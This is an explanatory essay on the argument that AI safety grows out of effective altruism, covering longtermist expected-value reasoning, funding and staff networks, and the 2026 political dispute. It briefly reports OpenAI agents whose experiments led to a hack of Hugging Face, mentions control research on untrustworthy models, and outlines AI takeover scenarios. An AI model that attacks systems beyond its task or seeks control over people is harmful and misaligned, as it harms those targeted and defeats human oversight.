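# Critiques of AI safety as effective altruism: speculative catastrophe, present costs and who may restrict whom

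## Effective altruism, longtermism and the critics' argument

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. It formed between about 2007 and 2011 around charities that fight poverty and disease. Many of its members now count advanced artificial intelligence among the gravest dangers humanity faces, and critics of AI safety often trace the whole field back to them. These critics say the field gives a hypothetical future catastrophe more weight than what people lose today, and gives a small group the power to restrict everyone else. KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a public radio guide to the factions, reports that the Trump administration took up a version of this charge in September 2026.

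### The basic terms

The standard definition of effective altruism comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) defines it as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and then acting on the answer. "Good" here tentatively means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. Toby Ord, another founder, gave an early example. He calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, and that by living modestly on a professor's salary he could pay for some 42,000 cures over his life. He publicly pledged the total, roughly £1 million.

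The results of a donation or policy are often uncertain, so effective altruists estimate its expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation* illustrates this with poker, multiplying the pot by the chance of winning and treating any positive result as a bet worth making. This omits the player's own stake, so any bet with a chance of winning looks good. Suppose the pot holds £100 and staying in costs £20. With a 30 per cent chance of winning, the expected value is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20, or £16, so the player should stay in. With a 10 per cent chance, it is 10 − 18, an expected loss of £8. Much of the quarrel over AI safety is about the equivalent of the player's stake, which is what people give up now for protection they may not need.

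An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. A war that killed a hundred million people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as living ones, that there may be far more of them, and that people today can affect their lives. A longtermist might fund work against engineered pandemics ahead of a clinic, because extinction would prevent future generations from existing. Strong longtermism holds that the effect on the long-run future is the most important feature of our most important choices.

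Effective altruism does not entail longtermism, and an effective altruist could spend a lifetime funding only bednets. When MacAskill states the impartiality requirement formally, he compares only worlds with exactly the same people. Extinction changes who will ever exist, so his definition leaves open how bad it is for future people never to exist.

AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing harm from AI systems, though in this debate the term mostly refers to work on severe or catastrophic harm from advanced systems. Typical work includes testing whether a model will help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values and safety rules. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* outlines the worst case, in which a machine uses superior intelligence to gain a decisive strategic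 advantage and its behaviour happens to be incompatible with human wellbeing. The machine need not be conscious or malicious for this to happen.

### How a charity movement came to AI

The moral argument behind effective altruism is older than the movement. In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit jobs in finance in 2007 to launch GiveWell. According to an AFP explainer in The Standard, GiveWell looked at how much good a charity does when others were looking at overheads and executive pay. In November 2009 Ord, MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. According to EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*,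 64 people joined in the first year and together pledged $21 million. A careers project, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011. The two groups wanted a shared legal organization, and in December 2011 seventeen people chose the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" for it in a vote. They had not intended the name as a public brand, but it caught on.

Effective altruism's concern about AI came largely from neighbouring groups. The rationalist community, an online circle devoted to careful reasoning about evidence and probability, grew up in the 2000s around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. His Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in 2000, before GiveWell. (KBIA lists Yudkowsky as an effective altruist and The Standard places him in a separate movement;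 the two overlap so heavily that either label is defensible.) The concern also came from philosophers, above all Nick Bostrom, who wrote a 2003 paper on the lives forgone when technology is delayed and the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. When organisers first surveyed the movement in 2014, 71 per cent of respondents supported work on global poverty, but 54 per cent already supported work on at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk. Respondents could pick several causes, so the figures do not rank them, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that effective altruism was a poverty movement that AI later captured. Large grants came afterwards. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell's partnership with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made AI a major priority in 2016. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*,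 justified the choice by the cause's importance, its neglectedness and the prospects of making progress. By 2022 longtermism and existential risk received 34.3 per cent of the movement's funding.

### The argument in five premises

Critics seldom lay out their case step by step. Assembled from its usual parts, it runs:

1. The urgency of AI safety derives from effective-altruist reasoning.
2. That reasoning multiplies uncertain probabilities by enormous stakes.
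3. The product overrides what people lose now.
4. Only a few people claim to be able to do the sums, and they thereby gain authority over others.
5. That authority is illegitimate.

Critics emphasize different parts of this argument. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, focuses mainly on where the ideas come from and who ends up in charge. His *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026) calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and likens its adherents to Lenin's vanguard, a cadre that claimed privileged insight into the future and a right to make others comply. In a post that ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reproduces in Spanish, he adds that Lenin's vanguard claimed to know history's inevitable course, while the new one claims to know its probable course. *I mapped 25+ GB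 of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican's partisan investigation of the movement's networks, illustrates the trade-off against present needs most plainly, with the example of spending a billion dollars on a future AI catastrophe instead of on malaria in children.

*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leading article from The Economist in the Hindustan Times, is the fullest single statement of the critics' argument. It argues that any calculation involving billions of people and uncertain futures has huge margins of error, and that extinction is so dire that, in a crude arithmetic, even a small chance of it outweighs present concerns. It also objects that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI. Yet it grants that the movement has a point about AI's risks and has been impressively good at predicting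 AI's progress.

That combination is consistent because the first three premises concern a way of reasoning and the last two concern power. Flawless calculations would not settle whether the people who did them may restrict anybody else, and a parliament with every right to legislate could pass a law based on terrible calculations. The first premise has its own weakness, because it is a claim about intellectual origins, and a bad argument for a conclusion does not make the conclusion false. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* treats the popular versions of all these philosophies as absurd and acknowledges that their prominence among people who fear AI gives the editor pause, but it does not conclude from this that AI is fine.

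Karnofsky's record also shows that the premises are separate. In June 2010 GiveWell (2010) told readers that the Singularity Institute did not look like a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. Two years later, in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) called the institute's claims wrong and poorly argued, and rejected the idea that even a small chance of its being right was reason enough to support it. He noted that the institute's representatives did not ask for support on that basis either. So one of the people who later directed the most money to AI safety had already publicly rejected the inference that critics think motivates the field.

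In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) traces his change of mind to a question about experts. He had wondered why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried, and guessed that they had good reasons they had not bothered to write down. As he got to know AI researchers, he concluded that no academic field specialized in the question. He credits effective altruists with much of the attention the subject had received by then, which supports the critics' claim about its origins. If no established discipline has the relevant expertise, it is also easier for a self-selected group to assume authority over the subject, as the critics fear. But his explanation does not rely on multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes, which counts against the critics.

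Karnofsky also reports becoming more willing to take seriously arguments that are simple, show no clear flaw and have surprising conclusions. The Economist's writers hold nearly the reverse view, that an argument with an intolerable conclusion must contain a hidden faulty step. Much of the disagreement over AI safety comes from this difference in temperament. Karnofsky's rule, followed by itself, leads people to accept clever mistakes, while the Economist's would have led them to reject some moral conclusions that people once found intolerable and now take for granted. To his credit, Karnofsky says he is not certain that he was right to change.

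Defenders have a more general reply to Sankar, who describes effective altruism as a "utilitarian philosophy". MacAskill calls it a project that makes no moral claim, so that people with very different ethics can join, and he rejects any commitment to maximising the good where doing so would violate someone's rights. This is a fair answer to a critic who thinks the definition permits coercion. It is weaker as a description of what members believe, since MacAskill says he chose the definition partly for its public usefulness. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, 56.5 per cent called effective altruism a duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent called it an opportunity. These figures should be read cautiously, because MacAskill warns that the sample was not random, and two years earlier, when respondents could answer "both", 42 per cent did so and only 21 per cent chose obligation alone.

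Critics on the left tend to revise the claim about authority. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the power comes from wealth and that the moral reasoning excuses it afterwards. Someone who holds this view can consider the authority illegitimate regardless of whether the calculations were done correctly, or done at all.

### Two meanings of "present costs"

Critics who say that AI safety neglects the present mean one of two things. Some mean present harms caused by AI systems and the companies behind them. KBIA calls this camp AI ethics and names Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, as a notable voice. Its members point to facial recognition and hiring software that perpetuate bias, exploited workers, mass surveillance and the environmental burden of data centres. Some of them argue that talk of extinction distracts from holding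 companies to account. Other critics mean the benefits that people lose when governments or companies slow, withhold or regulate AI. These critics include the investor Marc Andreessen, the former White House adviser David Sacks, the Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and think tanks such as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) says that proposals for a ban "rest on speculation, not evidence" and that a ban would halt progress in science.

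Harms that AI already causes and benefits lost to regulation require different evidence. An investigator can find a rejected job applicant or a surveilled worker, but no one can name the patients who would have received a cure that regulation prevented. Anyone who claims that loss has to estimate what would have happened without the rule. ITIF's claim that a ban would halt scientific progress is therefore a speculative forecast, as are predictions of extinction, though ITIF's may be better founded given what AI already contributes to medicine and materials research.

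The camps also don't line up neatly with left and right, or with views about superintelligence. *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, in the conservative magazine Compact, objects to what AI is already doing to freedom, virtue and culture, and concludes that society should limit the technology's spread and stop pursuing superintelligence. By contrast, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* grants that AI-enabled warfare, environmental damage and lost jobs deserve serious attention, but complains that large companies talk up AI's dangers to block open-source competitors. The writer Cal Newport thinks superintelligence is a fantasy but still blames the laboratories for recklessness. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. His example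 is the OpenAI experiments that led to the hacking of the software platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. He too thinks that an imagined future is overriding present losses, but he thinks it does so by speeding AI up.

Critics who agree that a hypothetical catastrophe should not override what people lose now can still reach opposite conclusions about a mandatory delay, without estimating the probability of extinction. Suppose a law makes developers wait ninety days between finishing a model and releasing it, while outsiders test it. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the released model would help doctors prevent ten deaths a day, but that employers using it would unfairly reject a thousand job applicants a day until someone found and fixed the fault. The delay would then result in 900 deaths that the model could have helped prevent, and would spare up to 90,000 people an unfair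 rejection. A critic concerned with present harms would support the law for the applicants' sake, provided that the testers check for discrimination and do not spend the whole ninety days on scenarios of machine takeover. A critic more concerned with the harm restrictions cause would want the law repealed because of the patients who would die during the delay.

The details of the law could still bring them closer. Daniel Castro, whose argument ITIF summarises, prefers incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems to prohibition. A critic like him might therefore accept the same tests if they took place after release, when the doctors already had the model.

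## How closely AI safety is tied to effective altruism

The critics' first premise is that AI safety gets its urgency from effective-altruist reasoning. They usually support it by pointing to the field's staff and donors, and they are mostly right about those. But a laboratory staffed and funded entirely by effective altruists could still have reasons for caution that anybody could accept. The premise holds only if the field's arguments also rest on effective-altruist ethics, and the evidence for that is much more mixed.

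### Who works in the field and who pays for it

The critics' favourite example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Standard, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, once shared a home with Karnofsky. Karnofsky later married Amodei's sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and he now works for the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Some of Anthropic's early money came from the same circles. Wilcox's hostile opinion piece, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (2026), names two of the investors. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million round in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a much larger one in 2022.

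Anthropic's leaders reject the effective altruist label. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she does not identify with the term, and that Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps develop the document that sets out how Claude should behave, said effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". According to Ya Libnan's *AI’s man of the moment* (2026), Anthropic says Dario Amodei does not identify as an effective altruist but sympathises with some of the movement's tenets. These statements may well be accurate about how the leaders see themselves, but they do not answer critics who ask where the company's first money came from.

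OpenAI's ties are looser. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017 and Karnofsky joined its board, but Elon Musk, who already regarded AI as a threat to humanity, had helped found it two years earlier. Effective altruists have since gravitated to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Forlini (2026) explains in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that they believe fervently in both the good AI could do for humanity and the harm it could cause. So the movement includes people who build the technology as well as people who want to restrain it.

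The ties are closest among the groups that check the companies' work. OpenAI brought in two such groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate its agents, and both came from one small network. METR measures what AI models can do on their own, and Redwood studies how to keep control of models that may not be trustworthy. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, traced their staff's connections. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, started an effective altruism society at Exeter in 2015 and built METR inside a research centre that Paul Christiano ran. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write the two groups' joint report on the Hugging Face incident, is married to Christiano and used to work for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving also supports Redwood with a $36 million grant.

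How much the movement spends on AI is harder to establish. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, counted $5.9 billion over six years, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* repeats the figure. But that total includes left-of-centre political causes, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI safety. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health and development has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI. This is consistent with the movement's funding in 2022, when only about a third went to longtermism and existential risk. That is good evidence against the view that effective altruism is a front for AI safety, but it doesn't show how far AI safety relies on effective altruism, because a rich movement can spend a minor share of its budget on a small field and still provide most of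 that field's funding.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic did so in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Stan infers from Berger's projection that money for independent scrutiny of the AI companies would rise and fall with those companies' share prices.

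Effective altruists have also openly sought influence in government. In a 2017 talk Jason Matheny, then at the US intelligence agencies' research arm and later head of the RAND Corporation, told an effective-altruist audience that people in even fairly junior posts can "wield incredible influence". Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quotes an unnamed former defence official who accuses him of later planting like-minded people in government and think tanks. A RAND spokesperson replied that Matheny encourages talented young people to enter public service and wants a wide range of views. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to fund, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices. Industries and campaign groups also place people in government, so the practice is not sinister in itself.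 The fair complaint is about disclosure, since a senator who takes advice on AI from a fellow should know who pays the fellow's salary.

### Whether the field shares a doctrine

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, think that a common ideology lies behind all this. Their paper *The TESCREAL bundle* appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024. The acronym covers seven movements:

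- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings;
- extropianism, which looks forward to settling space and to new, posthuman kinds of mind;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon;
- cosmism, which is close to extropianism;
- rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

Gebru and Torres ask why AI companies treat artificial general intelligence, a machine that could match or outdo people at almost any intellectual task, as a goal that needs no defence. They argue that the ideal behind it descends from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive among the people now pursuing it. On their account, talk of "safety" and of "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid responsibility for systems that harm marginalised groups. They also make a separate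 engineering argument that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can test these for safety but nobody can test an undefined, all-purpose system.

*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan's reply in the magazine Asterisk, grants that the label "TESCREAL" helps an outsider. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while Andreessen blames people who delay AI for deaths among the sick and hungry. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find hard to tell apart because both believe in elections. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to infer a single creed from the shared assumptions behind a conversation. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting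 transhumanism or extropianism.

Brennan's example of Yudkowsky and Andreessen also limits how far the bundle supports the critics' first premise. If the same ideology leads one man to demand that AI development stop and the other to demand that it speed up, it cannot explain why anyone wants restrictions. It may still explain why both men take artificial general intelligence so seriously, which is closer to what Gebru and Torres set out to explain.

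Brennan overreaches when he maintains that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts and that philosophy has little to do with it. On his account, people who think AI might cause extinction within thirty years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about the climate. But people have to get these beliefs from somewhere. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, also published in First Monday in 2024, examined four places where the field forms its opinions: its web forums and careers advice, its forecasting, its research and its prize competitions. They concluded that ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk are foundational to the field, and that the overlapping groups had merged into one community, in which recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student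 might meet the argument that AI could cause extinction on a forum, take up AI safety work on a careers adviser's suggestion, and end up writing forecasts that the next student reads. Every discipline trains its own successors, so this does not make the forecasts wrong, but it does mean that a factual belief about AI can spread together with a moral outlook, even though neither implies the other.

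Effective altruists themselves differ in moral outlook. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with the movement. Of these, 61 per cent favoured using the movement's resources to relieve the present suffering of people and animals, and 35 per cent favoured long-term causes, which at that time included AI safety. He says concern about AI has since grown greatly inside and outside the movement. Singer has often complained that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction by AI, but he wants AI brought under control because he no longer regards an AI catastrophe, even one short of extinction, as a long-term matter.

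That change of date matters to the critics' argument. In the 2000s, when machines could do little, anyone who put AI ahead of malaria had to care about people in the distant future, and longtermism gave them a reason to. Someone who expects the danger within a few years doesn't need to consider future generations, because the victims would be people alive today. Longtermism probably helps explain why effective altruists took up the subject early, but it is much less useful for explaining why a researcher who fears dying before 2030 wants a slowdown.

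### From FTX to the White House memo

Two scandals had damaged effective altruism's reputation before the present dispute began. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. He had said he went into finance to make a fortune to give away. The New Republic reads his candid exchange with a journalist after the collapse as an admission that his altruism had been a cover for pursuing wealth and power. The movement had grown steadily until the collapse, and several difficult years followed. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but he returned within a week. Two of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, and many people in Silicon Valley blamed the movement. Toner has since said that the board acted because Altman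 had withheld information from it.

David Sacks opened the current round of criticism in May 2025. He said on the *All-In* podcast that superintelligence beyond human control and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic hyped them far beyond the evidence, and he suspected an agenda. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes the podcast approvingly. By October Sacks was accusing the company of using fear to capture its regulators. He has also described organisations linked to effective altruism as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher rules. The president later went further and claimed that the warnings were baseless.

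The dispute became national in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and at the end of that month about 1,300 employees of the leading American laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automated development of AI. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post was viewed more than 100 million times. Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed.

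Trump called the warnings a hoax and himself the "Hoax Buster". On 15 September, Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that the president had recast the safety debate in starkly personal terms. The same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the call for a slowdown came from a deep-rooted and dystopian ideology. Singer believes Michael's remark was the first public suggestion that effective altruism lay behind Amodei's appeal, but commentators on X had already linked the movement to Coxon. DataRepublican, who later published a map of the movement's network, describes how they traced funding to nonprofits such as METR and repeatedly found the words "effective altruism".

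Michael's office then posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on its X account. According to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), the New York Post portrayed the movement as a group of "woke elitists", then ran a story about the private life of Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that barely touched on his work. Michael told Fox that a "coordinated campaign" was scaring people into irrational decisions that would benefit some established companies.

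In the week of 21 September, a memo by a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House circulated inside it. Singer gives the memo's title, which presents it as opposition research. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it prefers "shrimp over families" and "future hypothetical people over the living". The memo names Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement's network and calls his family's connections "The Anthropic knot". It also lists abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, though Curi and Caputo point out that it does not directly tie any of these to Amodei. Three days after Curi and Caputo's story appeared, news broke that Trump had personally invited Amodei to dinner, which suggests that the president did not take the memo's account of him very seriously.

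Singer replied that the memo exaggerates his importance to the movement and cites his most controversial opinions on other subjects without showing that they influenced it. He also pointed to what effective altruists have done for the poor. GiveWell estimates that the $2.6 billion donors have sent to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. This giving is an answer to the charge that the movement is sinister, but it has no bearing on whether its members are right about AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism was more conciliatory. Robinson told AFP in November that the movement's ideas are strange enough for people to misread them in good faith, that it could explain itself better, and that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that effective altruism has no leader, but concedes that as a result "sometimes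 the story doesn't get told".

The most detailed accusation appeared on 29 October, when The Stanford Review alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to turn the Hugging Face incident into public support for a government slowdown. Its best evidence is that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, from an account less than a week old with no followers. Wilcox adds that a communications firm was seeking more interviews for him for the following day. If these details are right, somebody planned the publicity, as people who resign in protest often do. The details do not show that effective altruists directed it, or that Coxon misreported what his colleagues believe.

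Other connections the newspaper draws are weak. It treats an account on the EA Forum, which anyone can open, as a sign of allegiance. It describes Tallinn as the current leader of the Future of Life Institute, but the institute's president is the physicist Max Tegmark. After acknowledging that the proposed slowdown might well reduce existential risk, it ends by suspecting the network of "ultimate motives" that it never identifies.

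The dispute continued on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay asking for mandatory safety tests, government power to stop the training and release of models, and a limit on how fast AI improves itself. Sacks answered that the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious". The campaign does not seem to have calmed the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI appeared to grow after the attacks began.

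### What a tie can prove

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its tail, and chemists accepted the structure because it fitted their experiments. If Gebru and Torres are right that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence descends from eugenics, that is a good reason to look for eugenic assumptions in it. But whether such a machine would be dangerous is a separate question, and the memo's line about shrimp is even less relevant to it.

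A claim's origins matter when people cannot check it and have to trust whoever makes it. Most citizens and legislators are in this position with forecasts about AI, so they reasonably consider how many people agree, but that number can mislead when those people share a background. Suppose a donor hires ten researchers who already think AI is dangerous, and all ten then issue warnings. They would have done so whether or not the danger was real, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond what each of them believed at the start. An experiment that one of them runs afterwards could still add a good deal, provided others can repeat it.

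Averaging forecasts improves accuracy less when forecasters tend to make the same errors. If *n* forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*, their average forecast is only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under two. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who work on AI safety, but it is unlikely to be zero because many of them share forums, employers and donors.

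The network maps give critics their strongest support for the point that many of the people and groups warning about AI are not independent of one another. The 1,300 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are much weaker evidence than 1,300 separate judgements would be, since the signatories work in a few companies, read much the same research and signed the same text. Humans First, an AI campaign with a following among Trump's supporters, grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, and its early money came from Open Philanthropy, so it is weaker corroboration from the opposite political camp than it appears. A legislator who hears from METR, Redwood and Humans First should not treat them as three unconnected sources. However, the evidence for the attack on Hugging Face does not depend on these groups. Hugging Face reported the attack as its victim, and OpenAI admitted, against its commercial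 interest, that its own agents were responsible.

Critics of effective altruism have networks too. Peter Thiel co-founded both the Stanford Review and Palantir, whose technology chief compares effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard. The New Republic also lists Thiel among the people who have publicly embraced and funded parts of the effective altruism movement. A map of Thiel's connections would therefore include both the movement and its critics, and it would establish nothing about AI.

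Because effective altruists are connected to one another, their agreement carries less weight, and warnings from people outside the movement matter more. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He was not an effective altruist, and his argument was technical and did not depend on the movement's ethics. He came to think that machines might overtake human intelligence much sooner than he had supposed, because digital systems can copy what they learn exactly to thousands of others, whereas people have to teach one another slowly.

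Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, changed his mind in the same year, after he saw from ChatGPT that AI was advancing faster than he had expected. He has written of his fear for his children and grandson. He has closer financial ties to effective altruism than Hinton does. Open Philanthropy funded safety research at his Montreal institute in 2017, and it and Tallinn later backed LawZero, the safety nonprofit he launched in 2025. But he still thought human-level AI was far off when the first grant came, so that grant evidently does not explain his present view. The two men's shared training does not inevitably lead to their conclusion either, because Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with them, thinks fears of extinction are misplaced.

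In a 1951 lecture, long before effective altruism existed, Alan Turing suggested that once machines began to think they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Singer mentions this warning because it predates the movement, and it does refute the idea that effective altruists invented the fear. But it provides little evidence about today's systems, because Turing had none of the relevant evidence. His warning is also not entirely independent of later ones, since the writers who alarmed the rationalists and effective altruists had read him.

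## The expected-value argument for putting extinction risk first

Critics of effective altruism most often attack the expected-value argument for putting extinction risk first. Its defenders estimate how many people could live if humanity avoids extinction, then multiply that number by a small increase in the chance of avoiding it. They conclude that the expected benefit is larger than almost any good that anyone could do for people alive now.

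### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with the potential lives lost by delaying space settlement. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, could hold 10²³ people if an advanced civilisation settled it, assuming 10¹³ stars and ten billion people around each. Every second of delay therefore forfeits more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if people could live as computer simulations.

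So far this is an argument for hurrying. Bostrom reverses it by comparing the loss from arriving late with the loss from never arriving. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses one per cent of it. A one per cent chance of never getting there has the same expected loss. He concludes that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The same reasoning would justify a ten-year pause in AI that lowered existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point. That should alarm critics who care about the harm restrictions do, because almost any rule that reduced the risk at all would pass such a test, whatever patients or workers lost in the meantime.

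Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) contains a version that needs no space travel. Suppose a billion people live on Earth at any time, for a billion years, and each lives for a century. That makes 10¹⁶ lives. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so reducing the risk of extinction by that much is worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, opens his critique with this passage, in which Bostrom calls the result "at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives".

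Anyone who concludes from this that extinction risk should come first has made five assumptions:

- A vast future is possible.
- Future lives count as much as present ones.
- Bringing good lives into existence makes the world better.
- People alive now can change the probability that this future happens.
- People should do whatever has the highest expected value.

Bostrom addressed his 2003 conclusion mainly to utilitarians, who already accept most of the moral assumptions on this list. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) tried to reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend charitable money or choose a career, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which begins about a hundred years from now. They also claim that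 every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

They test the claim against insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for roughly $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Their main estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10²⁴. They consider this cautious, because even a 0.01 per cent chance of humanity filling the Milky Way would add 10³² expected lives. Their smallest estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that ten billion people per century live on Earth for a million years. The table shows how many lives they calculate each $100 would save or add.

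| $100 spent on | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate of future lives, only AI safety saves more lives per dollar than bednets, and its figures have the least evidence behind them. Astronomers can count asteroids, but for AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least one in a hundred such catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of this work. If both figures were 0.001 per cent, $100 would save only 0.001 lives, fewer than the same money spent on bednets. They consider it unreasonable to combine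 figures that low with the smallest estimate of future lives, but they also say that this is contentious and list the cost-effectiveness numbers among the weakest parts of their case.

Their conclusion is also narrower than critics tend to assume. It concerns how to spend additional money at a time when the world spends very little on these risks. Greaves and MacAskill say they are not sure that strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the long-term future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney say that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. Someone could accept all the figures in the table and still oppose large sacrifices for the far future.

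### People who may never exist

Derek Parfit, whose philosophy underlies much of this literature, asked readers to compare a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. People who hold a person-affecting view disagree. They think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who never exists is not worse off. Thornley's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper describes this view as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives".

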